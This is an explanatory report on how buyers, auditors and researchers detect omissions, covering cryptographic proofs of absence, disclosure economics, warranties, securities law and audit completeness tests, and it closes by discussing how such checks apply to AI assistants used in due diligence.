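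The legal duty to post results seems to increase how often sponsors do so. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* looked at trials of a class of diabetes drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 110 of the 124 trials covered by the duty, but for only 287 of all 811 that had reached their primary completion date. However, *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites evidence that some researchers left finished trials marked "ongoing" to avoid disclosing the results.

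The buyer can use a court's index in the same way to look for lawsuits, much as auditors use outside records to look for unrecorded debts. The index covers only that court, and the buyer has to know the subsidiaries' names.

### A short proof that a name is missing

In an alphabetical list, two neighboring entries are enough to show that a word is missing. A dictionary that goes straight from "pump" to "pumpkin" has no entry for "pumper". Cryptography makes it possible to prove this to someone who can't see the whole list.

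The method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. In practice, nobody can find two texts with the same hash, so publishing a hash commits the publisher to the text without revealing it. A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many entries into one. Suppose a court wants to let people check whether it has a patent suit against a particular company:

1. The court sorts its eight defendants alphabetically: Adams, Baker, Clark, Lewis, Nolan, Price, Stone and Young. It calculates a hash of each name, *h*₁ to *h*₈.
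2. It hashes these in pairs, so that *h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂), *h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄) and so on. It then combines the results in the same way to get *h*₁₂₃₄ and *h*₅₆₇₈, and finally the root, H(*h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆₇₈).
3. It publishes the root.
4. The buyer asks whether there is a suit against Morgan, the pump maker. The court sends the fourth and fifth names, Lewis and Nolan, and four hashes: *h*₃, *h*₁₂, *h*₆ and *h*₇₈.
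5. The buyer hashes the two names to get *h*₄ and *h*₅, and calculates *h*₃₄, *h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆, *h*₅₆₇₈ and the root.

If the result matches the published root, Lewis and Nolan are the fourth and fifth entries in the court's list. Morgan would have to come between them, so Morgan is not on the list. The buyer has seen only two of the eight names. For a list of a million names, the proof would need fewer than 40 hashes, or little more than a kilobyte.

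The buyer didn't have to see every name. In the earlier example of the covered digits, every digit had to be uncovered because seeing one revealed nothing about the others.

The proof therefore works only if the list is in order. If the court had put Morgan at the end of the list, after Young, the buyer's calculation would still succeed. Somebody has to check the order of the whole list once, or the court can use a variant called a sparse Merkle tree. This gives every possible name a fixed place, so the court can prove that Morgan's place is empty.

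The internet already uses proofs of absence. The domain name system translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, and its security extension, DNSSEC, includes "authenticated denial of existence". When someone asks for a name that doesn't exist, the server can return a signed record that lists the existing names immediately before and after it. DNSSEC relies on digital signatures instead of a Merkle tree, but the reasoning about neighbors is the same. Anyone can collect the whole list of names by asking repeatedly, so a later version uses hashes of the names to make this harder.

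### What such a proof requires

The collection's owner has to commit to it beforehand. If the seller removes the patent complaint from the data room and then publishes a root, every proof will be correct for a collection without the complaint. An early commitment still stops the seller from removing a file later without detection. An assistant's log could be protected in the same way. But a commitment also preserves mistakes, and would have preserved the grading program's actions in the airline records.

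The question also has to be one that a computer can evaluate exactly, such as "Is there a defendant named Morgan?" A proof that the answer is no doesn't rule out a suit against a subsidiary named Hale Valves, so the buyer has to think of each name and get a separate proof for it.

"Is any document material to this purchase?" is not such a question, because materiality depends on the buyer's decision and on what the buyer already knows, so nobody can sort documents by it in advance. The seller could have a language model label every file "material" or "not material" and commit to the labels. In principle, cryptography could prove that a particular model had read all 40,000 files and labeled none material. The buyer would then know that the model had skipped nothing, but the model could still have mislabeled the complaint.

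## Disclosure duties and completeness tests in due diligence and auditing

A seller can remove a patent complaint from the data room, cryptographically commit to the remaining contents, and then give the buyer valid proofs about all of them. Buyers and auditors faced the problem of omissions long before such proofs existed. They attach penalties to omissions by the person who knows the facts, and they search records that person doesn't control.

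### Who fills the data room

An acquisition usually goes through these steps:

1. The buyer's advisers send the seller a request list. It might ask for all contracts worth more than $1 million a year and all pending or threatened lawsuits.
2. The seller collects the documents and puts them in the data room.
3. The buyer's lawyers, accountants and other specialists read them and send the seller further questions.
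4. The specialists write a report, which often covers only the problems they found.
5. The buyer decides whether to go ahead, ask for a lower price or demand protection in the contract.

The seller controls the second step. It can leave out the complaint, upload it the night before the deadline or file it under "Engineering". It can also read the request narrowly and omit a suit because it names a subsidiary. A reviewer who then read all 40,000 files without a mistake would still not find the suit. An empty "Litigation" folder could mean that there are no lawsuits, that nobody looked for any, or that the seller is hiding one.

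### Why silence can give the seller away

In 1981, two economists independently explained why hiding bad news may not help the person hiding it. Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a salesman whose customers assume that anything he withholds about a product is unfavorable. Grossman made a similar argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

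Suppose the pump maker is worth $300 million if it has no serious problems, $280 million if its largest customer is about to leave, and $270 million if it will lose the patent suit. The buyer thinks these three cases are equally likely and pays what the company seems to be worth. The seller knows which case is true and can either prove it or stay silent.

If the seller stayed silent in all three cases, the buyer would pay the average, $283.3 million. But a seller with no problems would do better to prove it has none and get $300 million. Silence would then mean one of the two problems, and the buyer would pay only $275 million. A seller about to lose its customer would do better to admit it and get $280 million. That leaves only the seller with the patent suit staying silent, so the buyer can infer the suit and pay $270 million. Economists call this unraveling.

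The argument assumes that a seller can prove the company has no serious problems. No single document can prove this, but a warranty, which is a promise to pay if a statement turns out to be false, can take the place of proof. A seller who is sure that there are no lawsuits can cheaply promise to pay for any that turn up, whereas a seller who knows of one would expect to pay. A buyer can therefore also learn something from a seller's refusal to give the warranty.

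### When the seller may not know

Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, pointed out in 1985 that unraveling can fail if the buyer can't tell whether the seller has the information. For example, the competitor may have filed its complaint but not yet notified the pump maker. A seller who knows about the suit can then stay silent and appear not to know.

The table applies this to the example. It assumes that a seller who doesn't know the company's condition always stays silent, and that the buyer takes this into account.

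| Chance that the seller doesn't know | Problems that an informed seller hides | Price after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Patent suit | $270.0 million |
| 20% | Patent suit | $275.7 million |
| 80% | Patent suit or departing customer | $282.1 million |

If there is a 20% chance that a seller doesn't know whether the company faces a patent suit, a seller who knows of one and hides it gets $5.7 million more than the company is worth. Buyers as a group don't lose money, because they pay the same $275.7 million to sellers who don't know, whose companies are worth $283.3 million on average. But a buyer who makes only one purchase and gets a company with a suit has no other purchases to offset the loss.

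### Buyers who trust silence too much

Unraveling also requires the buyer to be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which one player could disclose private information to another. The informed players disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many of the uninformed players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

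The informed players also predicted the others' reactions accurately on average, and how much they withheld was closely related to these predictions. They therefore seem to have withheld information because they expected to get away with it.

In the pump example, a buyer who infers nothing from the seller's silence pays $283.3 million. A seller about to lose its largest customer then stays silent too, and a seller with the patent suit gains $13.3 million. Professional buyers may be warier than players in an experiment, but a company that makes one acquisition in ten years gets little feedback, and only about omissions that are eventually discovered.

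### Making the seller pay for an omission

If no rival has a reason to reveal the lawsuit, the buyer can use the contract to change the seller's incentives. In the purchase agreement, the seller makes many detailed statements about the company. One might be that no lawsuit is pending or threatened against the company or its subsidiaries, except those listed in Schedule 12. The seller has to fill in this list, called a disclosure schedule.

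If the seller leaves the patent suit off the schedule, the contract contains a false statement. The omission is hard to find, but once the suit surfaces, the buyer can prove the statement false with one document, the complaint.

An indemnity is the seller's promise to cover the buyer's losses if a statement is false. Suppose the seller avoids a $30 million price cut by hiding a problem, and would have to pay back the full $30 million if the buyer discovered it in time. If the chance of discovery is *d*, the seller's expected gain from hiding it is

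$30 million × (1 − *d*).

For the patent suit, *d* is close to 1, because the competitor will continue the case against the company's new owner. Polluted groundwater under the factory might go undiscovered for ten years, but many general warranties expire after a year or two. If the chance of discovery before the warranty expires is 20%, the seller expects to gain $24 million by staying silent. An indemnity therefore deters sellers from hiding a lawsuit much more than from hiding slow damage. Contracts also often cap the payment well below the sale price. A court may lift the cap if the buyer can prove fraud, but proving what the seller knew is difficult.

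The exact wording determines who bears the risk of ignorance. A seller that states flatly that there are no other lawsuits has to pay even if it had never heard of the patent suit. It therefore can't profit from pretending not to know and has a reason to investigate before signing. If the statement covers only lawsuits "to the seller's knowledge", the seller can again profit from pretending not to know, which is the problem Dye described.

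Sellers can respond by listing everything. Some go further and ask the buyer to treat the whole data room as disclosed. If the buyer agrees, a complaint buried among the 40,000 files no longer makes the seller's statement false, and the buyer again bears the loss if they overlook it. So buyers often insist that a disclosure be clear enough for a reader to understand the problem.

Insurance can also weaken the seller's incentive to disclose. Many buyers take out a policy that covers false warranties, and the seller may then pay little or nothing for an omission. The policy better protects the buyer if the seller has already spent the sale proceeds, but it shifts the loss to an insurer that knew less about the company than the seller did.

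### What securities law adds

Silence is harder to punish without a contractual promise. *Macquarie* shows how far American law goes in punishing public companies for it. Moab Partners, a shareholder, accused Macquarie of concealing how a coming limit on sulfur in ship fuel would affect a subsidiary. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P*, Moab complained that Macquarie had not disclosed how much of the subsidiary's storage business depended on No. 6 fuel oil, which is high in sulfur.

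Moab argued that this broke Item 303 of Regulation S-K, which requires companies to discuss known trends likely to affect their results. An appeals court held that such a breach could by itself support a claim under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the main U.S. rule against securities fraud. In April 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a shareholder can sue under that provision only if the missing information makes something the company did say misleading.

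The Court contrasted the rule with Section 11(a) of the Securities Act, which covers the registration statements that companies file before they sell securities. It creates liability for leaving out a material fact that the statement was required to contain. Congress can therefore impose liability even for a pure omission, but it has to specify what the document must include, much as a disclosure schedule does.

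In the Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab*, Moab warned that a ruling for Macquarie would give companies broad immunity for fraudulent omissions. The justices replied that shareholders can still sue over half-truths and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can still enforce Item 303. They did not decide whether two other parts of Rule 10b-5, on fraudulent schemes and practices, cover pure omissions.

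In a related case, Facebook's shareholders sued over filings that said user data could be misused, alleging that it already had been. A federal appeals court allowed the claim to proceed. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding whether such statements can be misleading.

The buyer of the pump maker should ask specific questions and get the answers in writing. A seller who never mentions litigation may have made no misleading statement, but listing only three of four pending lawsuits when asked for all of them is misleading.

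### The two directions of an audit

An auditor can't rely on the company's promises, because the audit is supposed to test them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for auditors of American public companies. Its *AS 1105* distinguishes between existence, which means the assets and debts in the accounts are real, and completeness, which means the accounts include everything they should.

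Auditors test existence and completeness in opposite directions. To test existence, an auditor picks an entry in the accounts and looks for the document behind it, such as an invoice. To test completeness, the auditor picks a document from outside the accounts and checks whether the accounts include the transaction it records.

| Test | Where the auditor starts | What the auditor looks for | Error it can reveal |
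|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A sale in the accounts | A shipping document | The company recorded a sale that never happened |
| Completeness | A shipping document | A sale in the accounts | The company shipped goods but didn't record the sale |

A citation check works like the existence test, because it starts from a sentence in the report. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on sampling, explains that an auditor can't detect omitted items by sampling recorded ones, and has to sample from a source that includes the omitted items. Taking a bigger sample of recorded items doesn't help, because even if every customer on the company's books confirms what it owes, the auditor has learned nothing about customers who aren't on the books.

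*AS 1105* treats evidence from a knowledgeable outside source as generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company. When the company itself produces a list, the auditor has to test whether it is complete or test the controls meant to keep it complete. When the company passes on electronic information from someone else, the auditor has to consider whether the company changed it. Asking managers is not enough on its own. A buyer who applied these rules to a data room would get the court records directly from the court.

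### Looking for debts in January's payments

A company can make itself look healthier by leaving debts out of its accounts. *AS 2315* suggests looking for such debts by sampling the payments the company made after the end of the year. Suppliers still expect to be paid, so a debt left out of the December accounts will often show up as a payment in January or February.

Suppose the pump maker's year ends on December 31. The auditor gets the bank statements for the next two months and examines every payment of $50,000 or more. For each one, the auditor checks when the company received the goods or services and whether the year-end accounts listed the debt.

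| Payment | Amount | When the company received the goods or services | In the year-end accounts? | Missing debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel castings | $120,000 | December 19 | Yes | None |
| Bearings | $90,000 | December 22 | No | $90,000 |
| Electric motors | $150,000 | January 8 | No | None, because the debt arose in January |
| Law firm | $60,000 | November and December | No | $60,000 |

The auditor also checks every twentieth smaller payment and finds $3,000 of missing debts. Dividing by the fraction sampled, 1/20, gives an estimate of $60,000 for all the smaller payments. Adding the $150,000 in the table gives $210,000. The auditor compares this total with the largest error the accounts could contain without being materially wrong, and allows for the chance that the sample had unusually few errors.

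The law firm's bill matters more than its size suggests. By asking what the work was for, the auditor learns of the patent suit, which appears nowhere in the accounts or the data room. *AS 2315* tells auditors to consider the nature and cause of an error as well as its amount. Under *AS 2505*, another PCAOB standard, the auditor asks the company's managers to write to its lawyers about litigation and claims, and the lawyers reply to the auditor.

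This search works because an unpaid supplier or lawyer has a reason to create the record that the company failed to keep. It doesn't work for debts that leave no such record during the two months. If the company ignored the competitor's letter threatening to sue, there may be no payment to find. A dishonest company could also pay the law firm from another company's account. The auditor would then need a different source, such as the lawyers' letters or the court's index.

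### Checking company filings against a list of AI incidents

Researchers can use the same kind of completeness test on a company's public statements. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, October 2026) started from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, rather than from company filings. It is the source of a November 2026 report that only 4 of 307 AI incidents had appeared in those filings.

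The database had 1,389 incidents dated between 2019 and 2026. Chincholikar and Chawla could match 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States, and more than half of those 307 incidents involved Alphabet or Meta. For each incident, they searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that the company filed with the SEC in the following 12 months.

| Most specific related information in the filings | Incidents |
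|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| A legal consequence, such as a lawsuit, but not the incident | 3 |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

The general language was often only loosely related to the incidents, and it matched both the kind of technology and the kind of harm for just 84 of the 278. Most of the incidents that did appear had a large financial or legal consequence. Zillow reported costs of about $304 million for closing its algorithm-assisted home-buying business, and General Motors reported a $478 million charge related to Cruise, its driverless-car company.

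Chincholikar and Chawla checked their search for missed disclosures by reading all the relevant filings for 40 incidents that seemed to be undisclosed. They found none and calculated, with 95% confidence, that the search had missed at most about 7%. That limit is too low for the largest group, the 278 incidents with general language. Only 20 of the 40 came from this group, and finding nothing in a sample of 20 gives an upper limit of about 14%, or nearly 40 incidents. Even at that limit, most of the 307 incidents would be missing from the filings.

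These results don't show that the companies broke the law. Chincholikar and Chawla didn't judge whether any incident was material, and many probably weren't. They also didn't search earnings calls or company websites, where some companies may have disclosed incidents. The database relies on press coverage, so it leaves out failures that never became public.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of these passages were generic, so one can infer little from a company's willingness to discuss AI risk. Counting the passages would show a large increase in disclosure, but not whether companies had reported the incidents that actually happened.

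### What studies of AI in due diligence measure

In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) counted false claims rather than missed issues, a distinction that matters to anyone who wants to use AI for due diligence. They had four AI systems write 1,440 investment memos on 30 public companies, using each company's official documents for one quarter. A program then split the memos into 77,272 claims and checked them against the same documents.

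The documents contradicted only 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims, depending on the system. But each memo contained about 50 to 60 claims, so 37% to 41% of the memos had at least one contradicted claim. The errors clustered in certain memos. If they had been spread at random, about 68% of the memos by Codex would have contained an error, rather than 37%.

People reviewed 200 of the contradicted claims and agreed with the program on 188. The paper also describes an audit of claims the program had marked as correct, but leaves the results blank, so it doesn't show how many false claims the program missed. The systems used models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may make fewer errors.

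Each memo had to fit into about 1,200 words plus a table, but nobody checked what the memos left out. The program did, however, find 132 cases in which Codex wrongly stated that a company had not disclosed a figure. In a memo on Home Depot, for example, Codex reported in three sections that growth in comparable sales was "not disclosed", although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%. The program could check that statement against the documents and reject it, but would have found no error if the memo had simply left out the figure. DeepSeek and Claude made no such errors, but that doesn't mean that they reported more of the figures.

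Other tests do measure missed material. Luo and colleagues cite FinanceGym, which grades research reports against lists written by experts and covers both completeness and quality. The leading systems got less than half of the available credit. For contract review, the closest test is *MExAS*, whose tasks included finding every clause of a given type. But not every clause of a given type is a problem for the buyer, so an agent could find every exclusivity clause without identifying the one that would block the buyer's plans.

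A law firm could test this more directly with past deals in which a serious problem emerged after the purchase. It could give an AI system the original data room and count how often the system reports the problem. The firm would also have to count false alarms and use deals that couldn't have appeared in the system's training data.

### What carries over to an AI assistant

Tests that start from the sources carry over almost unchanged, because they don't depend on who wrote the report. The buyer's accountant could get a year of statements directly from the pump maker's bank, pick out the payments to law firms, and ask what each one was for. If a payment was for work on the patent suit and the report doesn't mention the suit, the accountant has found the omission without reading the data room.

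An AI assistant can make these tests more thorough. *AS 1105* allows auditors to examine every item instead of a sample, for example when a computer can apply the procedure effectively to all of them. An assistant could trace all the year's payments to invoices and leave the unexplained ones to a person. It should not choose the source, however, because a blind spot in its research could then affect the test too.

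The buyer can also ask an assistant for something like a disclosure schedule. The assistant would then state, for example, that it searched a named court's index for the company and four named subsidiaries and found no suits, rather than give the buyer a report that doesn't mention litigation. The statement could be false, as Codex's statements about missing figures were, but the buyer can check it against a log or repeat the search in a few minutes. The buyer may also notice that the search left out a fifth subsidiary.

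The inference from silence applies less well to an assistant. The buyer can suspect a silent seller because the seller gains from hiding bad news. An assistant may have no such motive, and may be silent only because it never found the suit. Checking a log is more useful here than suspicion, because it can reveal whether the assistant opened the complaint. A buyer usually can't find this out about a seller.

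Penalties don't carry over directly, because an assistant has no money to pay an indemnity. Its developer can penalize omissions in training, but only those the scoring detects. If the assistant overlooks a lawsuit, its provider, the adviser who used it or the buyer bears the cost, depending on their contracts. Software providers commonly limit their liability, and advisers often cap theirs at a small multiple of their fee. An adviser who has to pay for omissions has a reason to check the court's index before signing the report. If neither the provider nor the adviser is liable, the buyer has to check the index.
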